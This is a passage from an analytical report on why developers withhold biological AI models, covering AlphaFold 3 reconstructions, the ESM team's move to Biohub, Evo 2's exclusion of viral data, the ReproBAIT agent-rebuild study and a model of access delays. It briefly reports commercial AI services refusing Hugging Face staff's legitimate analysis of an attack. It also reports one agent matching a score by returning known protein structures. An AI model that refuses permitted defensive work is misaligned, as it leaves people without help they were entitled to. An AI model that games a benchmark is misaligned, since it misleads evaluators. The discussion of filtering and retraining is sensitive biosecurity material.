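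The assessors' interests differ. Nick Frosst, one of Peppin's co-authors, co-founded Cohere, which sells language models and would bear some of the cost of stricter rules. Several other co-authors are academics, who tend to benefit from open models. Biosecurity organisations gain funding and influence when people take biological threats seriously, and government institutes set up to look for risks have a reason to find them. These interests don't make the assessors' conclusions wrong, and many of these people chose their jobs because of what they already believed about the risk.

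A developer that plans to launch a product benefits from a finding of low risk, while one that plans to withhold its model's weights can cite a finding of high risk as a respectable reason. It therefore helps to know whether the developer assessed the risk before or after deciding how to release the model, but outsiders can seldom find that out.

A reviewer can learn more from how an assessor reached a conclusion than from counting experts on each side. A useful assessment compares the new model with named existing tools on a specific harmful task, in enough detail for someone with opposite interests to repeat the test. If an assessment gives only a verdict, readers have to rely on the assessor's reputation, and then the assessor's interests matter a great deal.

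### How long AlphaFold 3 stayed exclusive

Marginal risk depends on both existing substitutes and those that will exist soon. If other groups will publish an equivalent model in six months, withholding the weights delays access by at most six months. AlphaFold 3 is the best-documented example of how long a closed biological model stays exclusive. Its developer did not consider it dangerous, but rebuilding it would have taken just as much work if it had been dangerous.

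Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1, a rebuilt version of AlphaFold 3, in November 2024, about six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*, two graduate students, Jeremy Wohlwend and Gabriele Corso, led the work, which took the team four months. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, explain that they first reproduced AlphaFold 3 from the description in its supplement and then looked for improvements. They estimate that training AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing time as training Boltz-1. They published everything, including the weights and training code, under a licence that allows commercial use.

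The detailed supplement and the public training data made this much easier. Even so, the team found the Protein Data Bank hard to work with, because thousands of biologists have contributed to it inconsistently over 70 years. Wohlwend told MIT News that handling it took knowledge of the field that "one just has to acquire". A group without that knowledge would have needed longer, and so would a group rebuilding a model whose developer had published no method.

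The project was partly funded by a programme of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction. The programme looks for medical defences against new biological threats. Its support shows that at least one security agency was willing to help pay for work that made an open equivalent of AlphaFold 3 available to everyone, though the funding was not a safety assessment of Boltz-1.

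#### How accurate the rebuilt models are

Wohlwend and colleagues reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's. Developers usually choose tests on which their own model does well, so independent comparisons are more informative. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) compared AlphaFold 3 with three models of similar design: Boltz-1, Chai-1 from the start-up Chai Discovery, and Protenix from the technology company ByteDance. The tests used 2,600 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, all published after the cutoff date for the models' training data.

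AlphaFold 3 accurately predicted the shape of the protein around the binding site in 92% of cases, compared with 90% or 91% for the other three models. When the researchers kept only one example from each group of similar structures, the figures were 87% for AlphaFold 3 and 82% or 83% for the others. All four models did much worse on molecules that bind in ways unlike anything in their training data. This weakness matters for designing new drugs, and having AlphaFold 3's weights would not fix it.

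The gap is larger for some other tasks. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* found that AlphaFold 3 generally outperformed Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at predicting how antibodies and T-cell receptors, two parts of the immune system, attach to their targets. EMBL-EBI describes Boltz-1's successor, Boltz-2, as still a bit behind AlphaFold 3, especially on antibodies. Antibodies are among the world's best-selling medicines, so Isomorphic Labs may have kept an advantage in a valuable area even after the rebuilt models came out.

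Woody Sherman, who chairs the OpenFold consortium's executive committee, offered one explanation for the remaining gap. He told Science News, in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, that developers make many small technical choices that never appear in the code or the supplement. His consortium, led scientifically by AlQuraishi, launched its own reconstruction, OpenFold3, on 28 October 2025, nearly 18 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. The consortium tried to match the original as closely as it could, but some differences remained.

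Drug companies began using OpenFold3 before its official launch. Five of them joined a project to train it on their private data without showing the data to one another. Only about 2% of the structures in public databases include a drug-like molecule, and each of the five planned to contribute between 4,000 and 8,000 such structures. Once a good open model exists, a company's private data may give it a bigger advantage than the original model's weights.

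By late 2026, the download page *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* offered seven models of this type from different developers, all under licences that permit commercial use, but not AlphaFold 3 itself. For most purposes, then, withholding the AlphaFold 3 weights kept companies from an equivalent model for about half a year, though the original developers have kept some lead on antibodies for more than two years.

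### What ReproBAIT adds

The people who rebuilt AlphaFold 3 were specialists. If AI agents can do similar work, a developer will have to assume that many more people can replace a withheld model. Muthupandiyan and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, studied this question in ReproBAIT, published in October 2026. Four AI agents each tried to rebuild three tools, making three attempts at each tool from the abstract of its paper and three from the full paper, 72 attempts in all.

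The table compares each rebuilt tool's score with the original's. Language models rated how complicated each tool was to build, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Tool | Complexity rating | What the score measured | Result with the full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed molecular design tool, code never published | 26 | Share of proposed molecules that are chemically valid | Agents averaged 99% to 101% of the original |
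| ProteinMPNN | 43 | Share of amino acids that match the natural protein | Agents averaged 77% to 110% of the original |
| RFdiffusion3 | 73 | Share of generated protein shapes that pass a folding test | No clear reproduction |

The result for the unnamed tool is the most relevant to a developer considering withholding code, because the agents could not have seen that tool's code before. An automated check found signs that an agent might have remembered details of the original in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN and 3 of 24 at the unnamed tool. But the unnamed tool was also the simplest, and its score is a low standard, because a molecule can be chemically valid and have no useful effect.

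One agent matched RFdiffusion3's score, but only by returning known protein structures. The best real attempt reached 60% of RFdiffusion3's score, and almost all of its designs had the same simple kind of structure, while natural proteins are much more varied.

This failure is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also ran RFdiffusion3's published training code on the same hardware, within the agents' 12-hour limit, and none of the resulting designs passed the test. The time limit may have made success impossible at any skill level. A person with a larger budget and several weeks might do much better, and so might a newer agent. But the language models gave AlphaFold 3 the maximum complexity rating of 100, so the study is no evidence that an agent could cheaply rebuild such a model today.

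The ProteinMPNN results give developers little reason to think that publishing less about a model will protect it. Agents given the full paper averaged 92% of the original's score, and agents given only the abstract averaged 85%. For the unnamed tool, the full paper made no useful difference. Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend more research on controlling access to data, which is different from data exclusion.

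SecureBio has an interest in showing that biological AI needs tighter control. But the researchers published every score, including those that make the threat look smaller, and they state that three tools are too few to support general conclusions.

### Whom the withholding slows

The rebuilt models and ReproBAIT both show that withholding usually delays other people instead of stopping them permanently. Some people wait much longer than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these delays mathematically. The paper covers AI models in general and takes most of its examples from cybersecurity, but its reasoning also applies to biological models.

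Suppose that a group cannot get a withheld model and looks for a substitute. It might build its own, steal the weights, or wait for another developer to release something similar. If the group finds substitutes at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the original model would help the group only if it still had no substitute, so the expected benefit of release to that group is:

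added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group. A group that needs six months on average has a λ of 2, and a group that needs 20 years has a λ of 0.05. The average times in the following table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Chance of still having none after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival drug company | 6 months | 14% | Almost zero |
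| State weapons programme | 1 year | 37% | Less than 1% |
| Lone misuser with little skill or money | 20 years | 95% | 78% |

With numbers like these, withholding the weights would do little to stop a state programme over five years, but it would hold back most lone misusers for the whole period. A developer that says it is withholding a model for biosecurity should therefore say whom it is trying to stop. The formula simplifies by assuming that a group is as likely to succeed in the first week as in any later one, while a real rebuild takes some minimum time. It still shows why the effect of a restriction can vary so much between groups.

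#### When a delay is worth more to the company

A short delay before rivals get an equally good model can be very valuable to a drug company. If the company finds and patents a promising molecule in that time, it can keep rivals from selling that molecule for many years. It can also sign partners while it is the only company with the technology. The half-year before Boltz-1 appeared could have been worth a great deal to Isomorphic Labs.

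The same half-year might do little against a patient misuser. A company loses money when it has to wait, but a person or programme with a long-term plan can carry it out later with a substitute. The delay then postpones the harm, and protects people only if someone uses the time to prepare, for example by improving how DNA orders are screened or developing a vaccine.

Commey calculates how likely such preparation is to succeed. In one example, a developer gives selected defenders the model a year before everyone else. On average, the defenders need two years to put protection in place, and the adversaries need three months to find a substitute. The defenders then have only an 11% chance of finishing first within the year. Extending their head start indefinitely would hardly help, because the adversaries would still usually finish first. A developer who justifies a delay as giving defenders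 time should be able to name those defenders and say what they are doing with that time.

#### When a delay is worth more to the public

Withholding a model can also reduce the risk of misuse while bringing little commercial benefit. A company gains little by withholding a model if a rival, such as a large drug company, has the engineers, computers and data to rebuild it in a few months. If the model has no obvious market, withholding it earns nothing. Yet in both cases the restriction could keep a dangerous capability from unskilled people for years. This is most likely with a model that is complex to build, depends on hard-to-obtain data, and is useful mainly for working with pathogens.

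AI agents may reduce that benefit. They most help people who could not have done the work themselves, who are also the people withholding would otherwise delay the longest. The attempts in ReproBAIT were cheap, but large models need far more computing power, which limits what a lone misuser can do even with good instructions or downloaded weights. Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese language model whose developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. Anyone may download it, but few people can run it on their own equipment.

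#### When withholding slows defenders

Restrictions can also delay people trying to prevent harm. Commey shows that withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. A vaccine laboratory may have less money than a state programme and, unlike that programme, will not steal the weights.

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face staff asked commercial AI services to help analyse the attack, but the services refused because the material looked dangerous, so the staff finished the analysis with an open model on their own machines. A hosted biological model that refuses all requests about viruses could obstruct a vaccine researcher in the same way. But the presence of faster adversaries is not enough to justify release, because release would also help lone misusers who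 have no other way to get the same capability.

Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy was best in some combinations. Controlled access was best in 18%, but this share ranged from 8% to 32% under narrower or wider assumptions. The inputs are illustrative, so these percentages don't measure how often real developers should withhold a model. The comparison does show that a developer cannot justify withholding a model simply by saying that it is dangerous. The decision also depends on how much defenders would lose, how many new misusers a release would create, and how quickly each group would find a substitute.

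A company's own interests can bias how it answers these questions. As Commey points out, controlled access protects subscription income and gives the developer data about its users, whether or not it improves security. The developer gets these benefits but doesn't bear the losses of the researchers it excludes, so it may withhold more than is good for the public even if it is sincere about the danger. Companies can also release too much, for instance to undercut a competitor or to make their own model the standard, because the victims of misuse would bear most of the harm.

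Withholding AlphaMissense's weights did comparatively little to slow defenders, since doctors and geneticists got the human predictions at once. The published code also gave skilled rivals a good deal of help, although they would have had to train their own weights. The release was least useful to someone who wanted to study a pathogen and lacked the skill to train a model. Johnson argued in Undark that Nature should have demanded the same kind of release for AlphaFold 3, because scientists could then have examined the model while bad actors could not have copied it quickly. His argument depends on rebuilding being slow and expensive. ReproBAIT suggests that this is no longer true of simple tools, and it may remain true of models as complex as those based on AlphaFold only until agents can rebuild something like RFdiffusion3.

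## Comparing releases with and without a commercial stake

A restriction that fits a misuse risk can still have a commercial motive, so a reviewer can't tell which motive mattered from the fit alone. It can help to compare two models, or two releases of one model, that would be about equally useful to a misuser but differ in how much money the developer could lose by sharing them. If developers become more open when the commercial stake falls, commercial interest probably explains part of the earlier restriction. If they keep the restriction when they have nothing left to sell, biosecurity or some other reason becomes more likely.

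Nobody can run an experiment that changes only the commercial stake in a model release, so the most useful comparisons are those in which little else changed. One team has nearly provided such a comparison, because it built protein models at a start-up and then took them to a non-profit.

### ESM3 and ESMC at a start-up

EvolutionaryScale was a public benefit company, a business that may make profits but has also committed to a social purpose. In June 2024 it introduced ESM3, a model that lets a user specify part of a protein's sequence, shape or function and then proposes the rest. The team used it to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% similar to that of the closest known one. The company reported in its launch post, *ESM3*, that the largest version has 98 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the model's weights.

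The company published the weights of the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, and offered the larger ones only through an API. AWSInsider (2024) reported that the API had opened to a limited group of testers and that customers would later get access through Nvidia's and Amazon's platforms. Under EvolutionaryScale's *Terms of Use* (2025), academics could use the API for free, while companies had to arrange a commercial licence or buy one through Amazon.

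Some of the company's measures addressed misuse. The developers excluded viral data from the small model's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to the model's download page, EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Users of the API had to tell the company if they planned to work with a "Sequence of Concern", and the company could then limit what they did.

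Other measures protected the business. People who downloaded the small model were not allowed to use it for commercial work or drug development. They also could not use it to train a similar model, even for non-commercial purposes. The download form asked applicants to describe their intended use, which might have exposed someone careless who planned to misuse the model. It also asked how they had heard about ESM3, probably for marketing purposes.

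EvolutionaryScale cited safety when it described the data it had left out. In its launch post, it did not cite safety as a reason for keeping the larger models behind the API, though it promised to evaluate the risks of its models before deploying them. The company also announced there that it was developing specialised versions for drug design.

The company later introduced a second family of models, ESM Cambrian or ESMC, in three sizes. ESMC models turn a protein's sequence into a set of numbers that other programs can use, for instance to predict the protein's structure. The company made each larger model harder to get:

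- **300 million parameters.** Anyone could download the weights and use them commercially. Under EvolutionaryScale's *Cambrian Open License Agreement*, users had to label any drug they developed with the model "Generated with ESM", even in disclosures to regulators.
- **600 million parameters.** Anyone could download the weights, but only for non-commercial use.
- **6 billion parameters.** The company published code but withheld the weights, and sold access through Amazon for what EvolutionaryScale's *Cambrian Inference Clickthrough License Agreement* calls "Inference Fees".

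Either commercial interest or biosecurity could produce this pattern, but the middle model's restriction to non-commercial use fits only commercial interest, because it would do little to stop an attacker.

### The same models at a non-profit

On 6 November 2025, Biohub (2025) announced that the EvolutionaryScale team would join it. Biohub is a non-profit medical research organisation that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded and fund. Alex Rives, the start-up's co-founder and chief scientist, became Biohub's head of science. In the announcement, Biohub promised to share datasets and models freely.

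The team's next big release, on 27 May 2026, included the weights of the largest ESMC model and of ESMFold2, a new structure prediction model built on it. Both carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone, including companies, use, change and redistribute them. Phylo (2026), a company that added the models to its research software that day, described the largest ESMC model as "fully open for the first time".

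| Model | At EvolutionaryScale, January 2025 | At Biohub, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | Weights public, non-commercial use only | Weights public, MIT licence |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Hosted access only | Hosted access only |
| ESMC, 300 million parameters | Weights public, commercial use allowed with attribution | Weights public, MIT licence |
| ESMC, 600 million parameters | Weights public, non-commercial use only | Weights public, MIT licence |
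| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | Weights withheld, paid access | Weights public, MIT licence |

The small ESM3 model provides the clearest comparison because only its licence changed. Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* describes the model, its training data and the exclusions in the same words as EvolutionaryScale's page. The model is as useful for misuse as it was before, so a change in risk cannot explain the new terms, and the earlier ban on commercial use almost certainly protected the company's business. But EvolutionaryScale had never presented that ban as a biosecurity measure, so this is not evidence that it used biosecurity as a pretext.

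The largest ESMC model is more relevant to the suspicion because the developers had withheld its weights. It appears to be the same model that the start-up sold access to. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*, the post that introduced the family, and Biohub's own model page list the same number of layers and the same amount of training compute. Biohub has edited the post since the move, so the match is strong evidence but not proof. If biosecurity alone had been enough reason to withhold these weights, the team would have needed a reason to think the risk had fallen by May 2026.

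#### What Biohub said about safety

Biohub reported in its release notes, *A world model of protein biology*, that its safety team had assessed each part of the release and had considered comparable open models and tools. This is an assessment of marginal risk. The team also tested whether the models would help with specific tasks relevant to misuse, and put the details in an appendix to the scientific paper. One of the paper's co-authors is Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher who led the work on capabilities of concern described earlier. Pannu adds expertise to the team but, as a co-author, is not an independent reviewer.

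Biohub could therefore argue, without contradiction, that the weights added too much risk in 2024 but not in 2026. That would make biosecurity a possible reason for the earlier restriction. But EvolutionaryScale did not give this reason in its licence documents, and it was already willing to sell access to the model.

Biohub's website blocks certain keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins, but researchers whose legitimate work is blocked can request elevated access. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can avoid the blocks by downloading the weights and running the model themselves, so the blocks mostly affect people who can't do that. Biohub evidently thought this was enough protection for these models.

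#### The model that stayed closed

Biohub has not released the 98-billion-parameter version of ESM3. In November 2026, the EvolutionaryScale website listed three sizes of ESM3 on the API but downloadable weights for only the small one. Even the medium version remains closed, though at 7 billion parameters it is only slightly bigger than the largest ESMC model.

If commercial interest had been the only reason for withholding ESM3, Biohub might have released the larger versions too. Safety is one possible reason it did not. ESM3 generates new proteins, whereas the developers describe ESMC as a tool for representing existing ones. EvolutionaryScale also described removing viral data as a safeguard for the small open version, and a larger version that had learned from viruses would be riskier to share.

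There are also more ordinary explanations for keeping the larger ESM3 models closed. A model with 98 billion parameters is expensive to run, so fewer laboratories would benefit from downloading it. ESM3 is also two years old, and the team may have preferred to work on newer models. Amazon customers might still be paying for it. The distinction between generating and representing proteins is not a very convincing safety boundary, because Biohub's 2026 release included a system for designing new binders. Biohub gave no reason for the decision in its release notes, so anyone judging it would have to ask Biohub.

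### Evo 2 and the option of leaving data out

The non-profit Arc Institute, which has little to sell, lets anyone download the weights of its Evo 2 model. The developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They said they did not want an openly shared model to spread the ability to design viruses that harm people.

This data exclusion made the model less useful for some legitimate research and gave the institute no commercial advantage. A developer that makes such a choice is probably sincere about the risk.

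Evo 2 can write whole new genomes, while Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts the effects of changes to existing DNA, so Evo 2 seems the more worrying of the two. Yet only AlphaGenome's weights come with a non-commercial licence. In this pair, commercial stake predicts the limits on who may use a model better than hazard does, although the models do such different jobs that their risks are hard to compare.

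Data exclusion can have a commercial motive. A company could give away a model trained without viral data and sell the full version to vaccine developers. The exclusion would reduce misuse, but it would also protect a product. This concern does not apply to Evo 2, because the Arc Institute did not keep a fuller version to sell.

#### How selective the exclusion is

If a developer can remove the dangerous abilities and leave the rest intact, it has less reason to close the whole model. Outsiders retrained Evo 2 on viruses, but their experiment could not measure how much ability the original data exclusion had removed, because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other organisations published a study that included such a comparison.

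In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes using the design of ESM2, an earlier and widely used model from the ESM team. For each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data with some or all viral proteins removed. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any closely related proteins from other organisms.

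They then gave the models three tests. The first was to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein sequence. The second was to predict how mutations affect a protein, and the researchers checked these predictions against laboratory measurements. The third checked whether the models' internal calculations revealed which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect is clearest in the mutation results. Predictions improve as models get bigger, and the table gives the increase in average correlation with laboratory measurements from the smallest model (8 million parameters) to the largest (3 billion).

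| Type of protein | Improvement with all data | Improvement with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models got only about a third of the usual benefit of size on viral proteins, but nearly all of it on other proteins. Filtering had no clear effect on mutation predictions in the smaller models, but in the largest it reduced the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124. On the folding test, the two largest models became slightly better at non-viral proteins after filtering.

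Filtering out only human-infecting viruses achieved much of the effect of broader filtering. This narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the data, while the broadest removed 4.8%, over 40 times as much. Yet in the 650-million-parameter model, the broadest filter increased the error on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times as much as the narrowest. A developer can therefore keep plant and bacterial viruses in the data, so that the model remains useful for research on them, and still remove some of the ability that causes most concern.

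However, the effect was uneven across virus families. In the largest model, most of the decline in the first two tests came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and performance on some other families hardly changed. The researchers trained only one model design, and each version only once. They measured how well the models handle viral proteins, not how much the models would help someone cause harm.

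Excluding data also has a limited lasting effect, because someone with the missing data and modest computing resources can restore much of the lost ability by training the model further.

A developer that closes a model for biosecurity reasons should be able to explain why it didn't exclude the hazardous data and publish the weights. Good reasons might be that the exclusion wouldn't last long enough, that the model needs viral data for vaccine research, or that the danger comes from something other than viruses. If the developer never considered excluding the data, its biosecurity reason looks less carefully thought out. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that developers may also need to control access to the model or to the hazardous data.

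### IsoDDE and commercial secrecy without a safety reason

Isomorphic Labs' drug-design system, IsoDDE, shows what a company withholds when it has a large commercial stake and does not mention biosecurity. Isomorphic Labs (2026) said its announcement of 10 February 2026 offered "a glimpse" of what the system could do. It reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in Škrinjar and colleagues' benchmark, where molecules bind in unfamiliar ways, and produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions on a difficult set of antibodies. It said the system could also predict how strongly a potential drug binds to its target and find places on a protein where a drug might attach.

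Isomorphic Labs gave no reason for keeping the system to itself when it announced it. In a Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, the company's president, Max Jaderberg, attributed the advance to computing power, data and algorithms. The company did not plan to explain further, though he hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams. In a funding announcement, the company called its models "proprietary". It has a commercial interest in secrecy because it designs its own drugs and has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis.

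#### How scientists reacted

Scientists admired the results but were frustrated that they could not learn how the company had achieved them. AlQuraishi, who had criticised the closed release of AlphaFold 3, called IsoDDE "a major advance". He was most impressed by its performance on molecules very different from its training data, which suggested to him that the company had done "something pretty novel".

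Others tried to work out where the improvement came from. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic Labs had made extensive efforts to get private structural data from industry, and that outsiders could not tell how much this had helped. Gabriele Corso, a developer of Boltz-1, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was still finding improvements with public data. He saw IsoDDE as a standard for others to match and surpass.

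Corso leads an organisation that competes with closed developers, so he has an interest in saying that open models can catch up. The disagreement still matters because if better algorithms explain the results, other groups may rediscover those algorithms fairly soon, as they did with AlphaFold 3, whereas private data could keep the company ahead for much longer.

#### A later statement about biosecurity

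In July 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published a joint statement, *Our approach to bioresilience*. They said they were working to prevent misuse of their models and making some models available to trusted partners. Isomorphic Labs had also set up a unit that would use IsoDDE to design treatments and other medical countermeasures during outbreaks.

The companies did not give this as the reason IsoDDE is closed. Their example of the safety process was Gemini, Google's general AI model, and they made the statement five months after Isomorphic Labs had announced IsoDDE and kept it private. Anyone who cites the statement as the reason for the closure would be making the same mistake as those who attributed Nature's remark about biosecurity to Google DeepMind.

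#### Two points of reference

Reviewers can compare other cases with IsoDDE and Evo 2. Isomorphic Labs gave no biosecurity reason for closing IsoDDE and withheld everything, including the method. Evo 2's developers cited biosecurity, published the weights and left out only the data they considered dangerous. A company that cites biosecurity but withholds as much as Isomorphic Labs should expect more questions than one that withholds a specific component for a specific reason. The resemblance doesn't prove that the company shares Isomorphic Labs' motive, since a developer who truly considered a model dangerous might also keep everything private.

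### Other explanations for the difference

In these cases, the developers with a smaller commercial stake released more. But they also differed in other ways, so commercial interests may not explain the restrictions.

#### Time and competition

The largest ESMC model became openly available about a year and a half after the January 2025 terms. By then, other developers had released more capable open tools, so releasing the model added less risk than it would have earlier. The model was also worth less commercially, because customers had more alternatives. Both motives for withholding it had therefore weakened, and its release alone does not show which had mattered more.

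ESMFold2 is better evidence because it was new. Biohub reported that it beat AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, where AlphaFold 3 had kept its lead over the rebuilt models. According to Biohub, antibody-based therapies make up about a quarter of new drug approvals in the United States. A company with such a model would have had a strong commercial reason to keep it private for a while. Biohub gave it away at once, before competitors could catch up.

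IsoDDE and ESMFold2 also came out less than four months apart, so a general change in attitudes to openness cannot easily explain why developers treated them so differently. Such a change would also have had to reverse direction to explain the history of the ESM team, whose members released models openly before they founded the company, became more restrictive there, and became more open again at the non-profit.

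#### Differences between the models

IsoDDE makes several kinds of prediction that Biohub does not report for ESMFold2, so the two systems are not equivalent. No one outside Isomorphic Labs can test how far ahead IsoDDE is. A more capable system could carry more risk, so biosecurity might justify treating it more strictly, although Isomorphic Labs has not argued this.

AlphaProteo is the most useful comparison for investigating whether biosecurity is a pretext, because Google DeepMind mentioned biosecurity when it kept that model closed in 2024. Like Biohub's system, AlphaProteo designs binders. Biohub tested its designs on five targets related to cancer and the immune system. Between 36% and 88% of its small binders worked, as did 15% to 29% of its antibody-based designs. AlphaProteo's success rates ranged from 9% to 88% on the targets where it succeeded. The targets and tests were different,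 so these figures do not show which system is better, but the two systems can do similar things.

Biohub assessed its system and published it, which suggests that a developer with no drug business to protect can consider such a tool safe enough to release, at least in 2026. Biohub's decision does not show that Google DeepMind was insincere two years earlier, when fewer open tools could do the same work. A fairer test is whether Google DeepMind would reach the same conclusion about AlphaProteo today.

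#### What non-profits gain from openness

Non-profits have their own reasons to publish. An open model attracts users, citations, staff and press coverage, and shows donors what their money has achieved. When Biohub released its models, Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) repeated Biohub's claim that the system could compress years of research into hours or days. Chan said Biohub was "built on the belief that open science accelerates discovery". An organisation that believes this, and whose reputation depends on it, may be too quick to judge a release safe.

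A non-profit's release decision is not a neutral measure of what biosecurity requires, because a non-profit benefits from openness and so may restrict a model less than it should. A company benefits from secrecy and may restrict a model more than the risk justifies. If the two treat similar models differently, either could be wrong. Biohub carried out its own safety review, as Google DeepMind did for AlphaFold 3.

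#### Companies that publish their weights

Some developers with commercial interests release their models. Boltz, the organisation Corso leads, publishes open models and also has an agreement with the drug company Pfizer to train models on Pfizer's private data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes such private datasets as an increasingly important source of advantage. A developer in this position can give away weights it trained on public data and still have something valuable to sell.

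A developer's commercial stake depends on which component it withholds as well as on what type of organisation it is. A reviewer should find out how the developer earns money and whether releasing the withheld component would reduce that income. If a company sells access to its weights, it could lose customers by releasing them. If it earns its money by adapting models to clients' private data, it has less to lose by publishing the general model, so a biosecurity reason for keeping that model closed is easier to believe.

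## How developers defend closed release

Companies have defended keeping biological models closed on commercial, practical and safety grounds. AlphaProteo and Chai-2 are good test cases for these defences because both are commercially valuable systems that design new proteins, and their developers announced them without publishing them.

### What the developers of AlphaProteo and Chai-2 withheld

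Google DeepMind announced AlphaProteo on 5 September 2024. In their report, Zambaldi and colleagues name the sources of the training data and describe the system's two parts, a model that generates candidate proteins and a filter that predicts which will work. They do not explain how either part works. In a note after the conclusion, they wrote that they had left out the machine learning methods "due to biosecurity and commercial considerations". In its announcement, Google DeepMind linked only biosecurity to its plans for sharing the work, so anyone who read just the announcement would not have known that the company also acknowledged a commercial reason.

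Both documents promised a protein design "offering for the community", but neither gave a date. In July 2025, *Latent-X* (2025), a paper about a competing design model, still listed AlphaProteo among the models closed to other researchers. A year later, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs said they were giving trusted researchers access to Google DeepMind's latest AI systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. They did not say whether AlphaProteo was among them.

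Chai Discovery, the start-up behind Chai-1, also developed Chai-2, which designs antibodies and miniproteins (small binders like AlphaProteo's). The company's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports tests on 52 target proteins for which the Protein Data Bank contained no antibody. The company made at most 20 designs for each target and type of antibody. For 26 of the targets, at least one design worked. In a separate test, 68% of Chai-2's miniproteins bound. Some bound to TNF-alpha, a protein involved in inflammation and the only target for which AlphaProteo had failed to produce a binder.

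The technical report outlines Chai-2's main parts and names some of its training data. In its press release, Chai Discovery offered "early access" to "select partners" and gave no reason for the limit, though it may have given one elsewhere. *Chai-2 Redefines Antibody Discovery*, a blog post by another company, Medvolt, describes a "Responsible Deployment Framework" that favours low-risk uses and aims to ensure biosafety. This second-hand account does not make clear whether safety was Chai Discovery's reason for limiting access or only a condition it set for partners.

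The terms Chai Discovery has announced since then are commercial. In June 2026, it said that selected biotechnology companies on a platform run by the drug company Eli Lilly could try its miniprotein tools for free. The companies need a licence to test or improve the designs further. Chai Discovery also has agreements with Lilly and Pfizer.

| | AlphaProteo | Chai-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results for eight targets, data sources, a two-part outline | Results for 52 antibody targets and five miniprotein targets, some data sources, an outline of the main parts |
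| Withheld | The model and its machine learning methods | The model and most details of its method |
| Reason given | "Biosecurity and commercial considerations" | None in the press release; Medvolt mentions a biosafety framework |
| Access | None for outside researchers in July 2025; the 2026 offer to trusted researchers does not name it | Selected partners and licensees; free trials of miniprotein tools for some biotechnology companies |

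### A company may keep what it paid for

Developing a system like Chai-2 takes skilled staff, computing power and laboratory tests. Investors pay for these because they expect the company to have something its competitors lack. Chai Discovery raised $70 million in one funding round, and Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced new investment to expand its private drug-design engine. If such companies had to publish everything, investors might not fund the work at all. On this view, commercial reasons are enough to justify secrecy, and critics who demand a safety reason only encourage companies to invent one.

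Kohli cited Isomorphic Labs' drug business as a reason for restricting AlphaFold 3. Some people who want strict safety rules also accept commercial reasons for restricting release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers of general AI models should publish weights only after demonstrating that this is safe. But they also consider protecting a competitive advantage a legitimate reason to keep some components private, and ask developers to be precise about which components they share.

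Critics can reply that the company did not pay for everything that went into the model. Chai-2 and AlphaProteo were both trained on the Protein Data Bank, which scientists built, often with public money. A company that uses their work and shares nothing can look ungrateful. But the archive is open to companies as well as universities, and its users have no general duty to publish what they build.

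The commercial defence is a strong one for a company that states it openly and announces its results on its own website, but a company that relies on its commercial rights can't also expect credit for protecting the public.

Commercial developers can choose to be more open, as Chai Discovery did with Chai-1, which predicts structures. The company released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence and offered the model free through a web page, even for drug discovery. It was more secretive about Chai-2, which designs drugs. Chai-2 is more valuable and arguably more open to misuse, so either commercial interests or biosecurity concerns could explain the change.

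### A free server meets most scientists' needs

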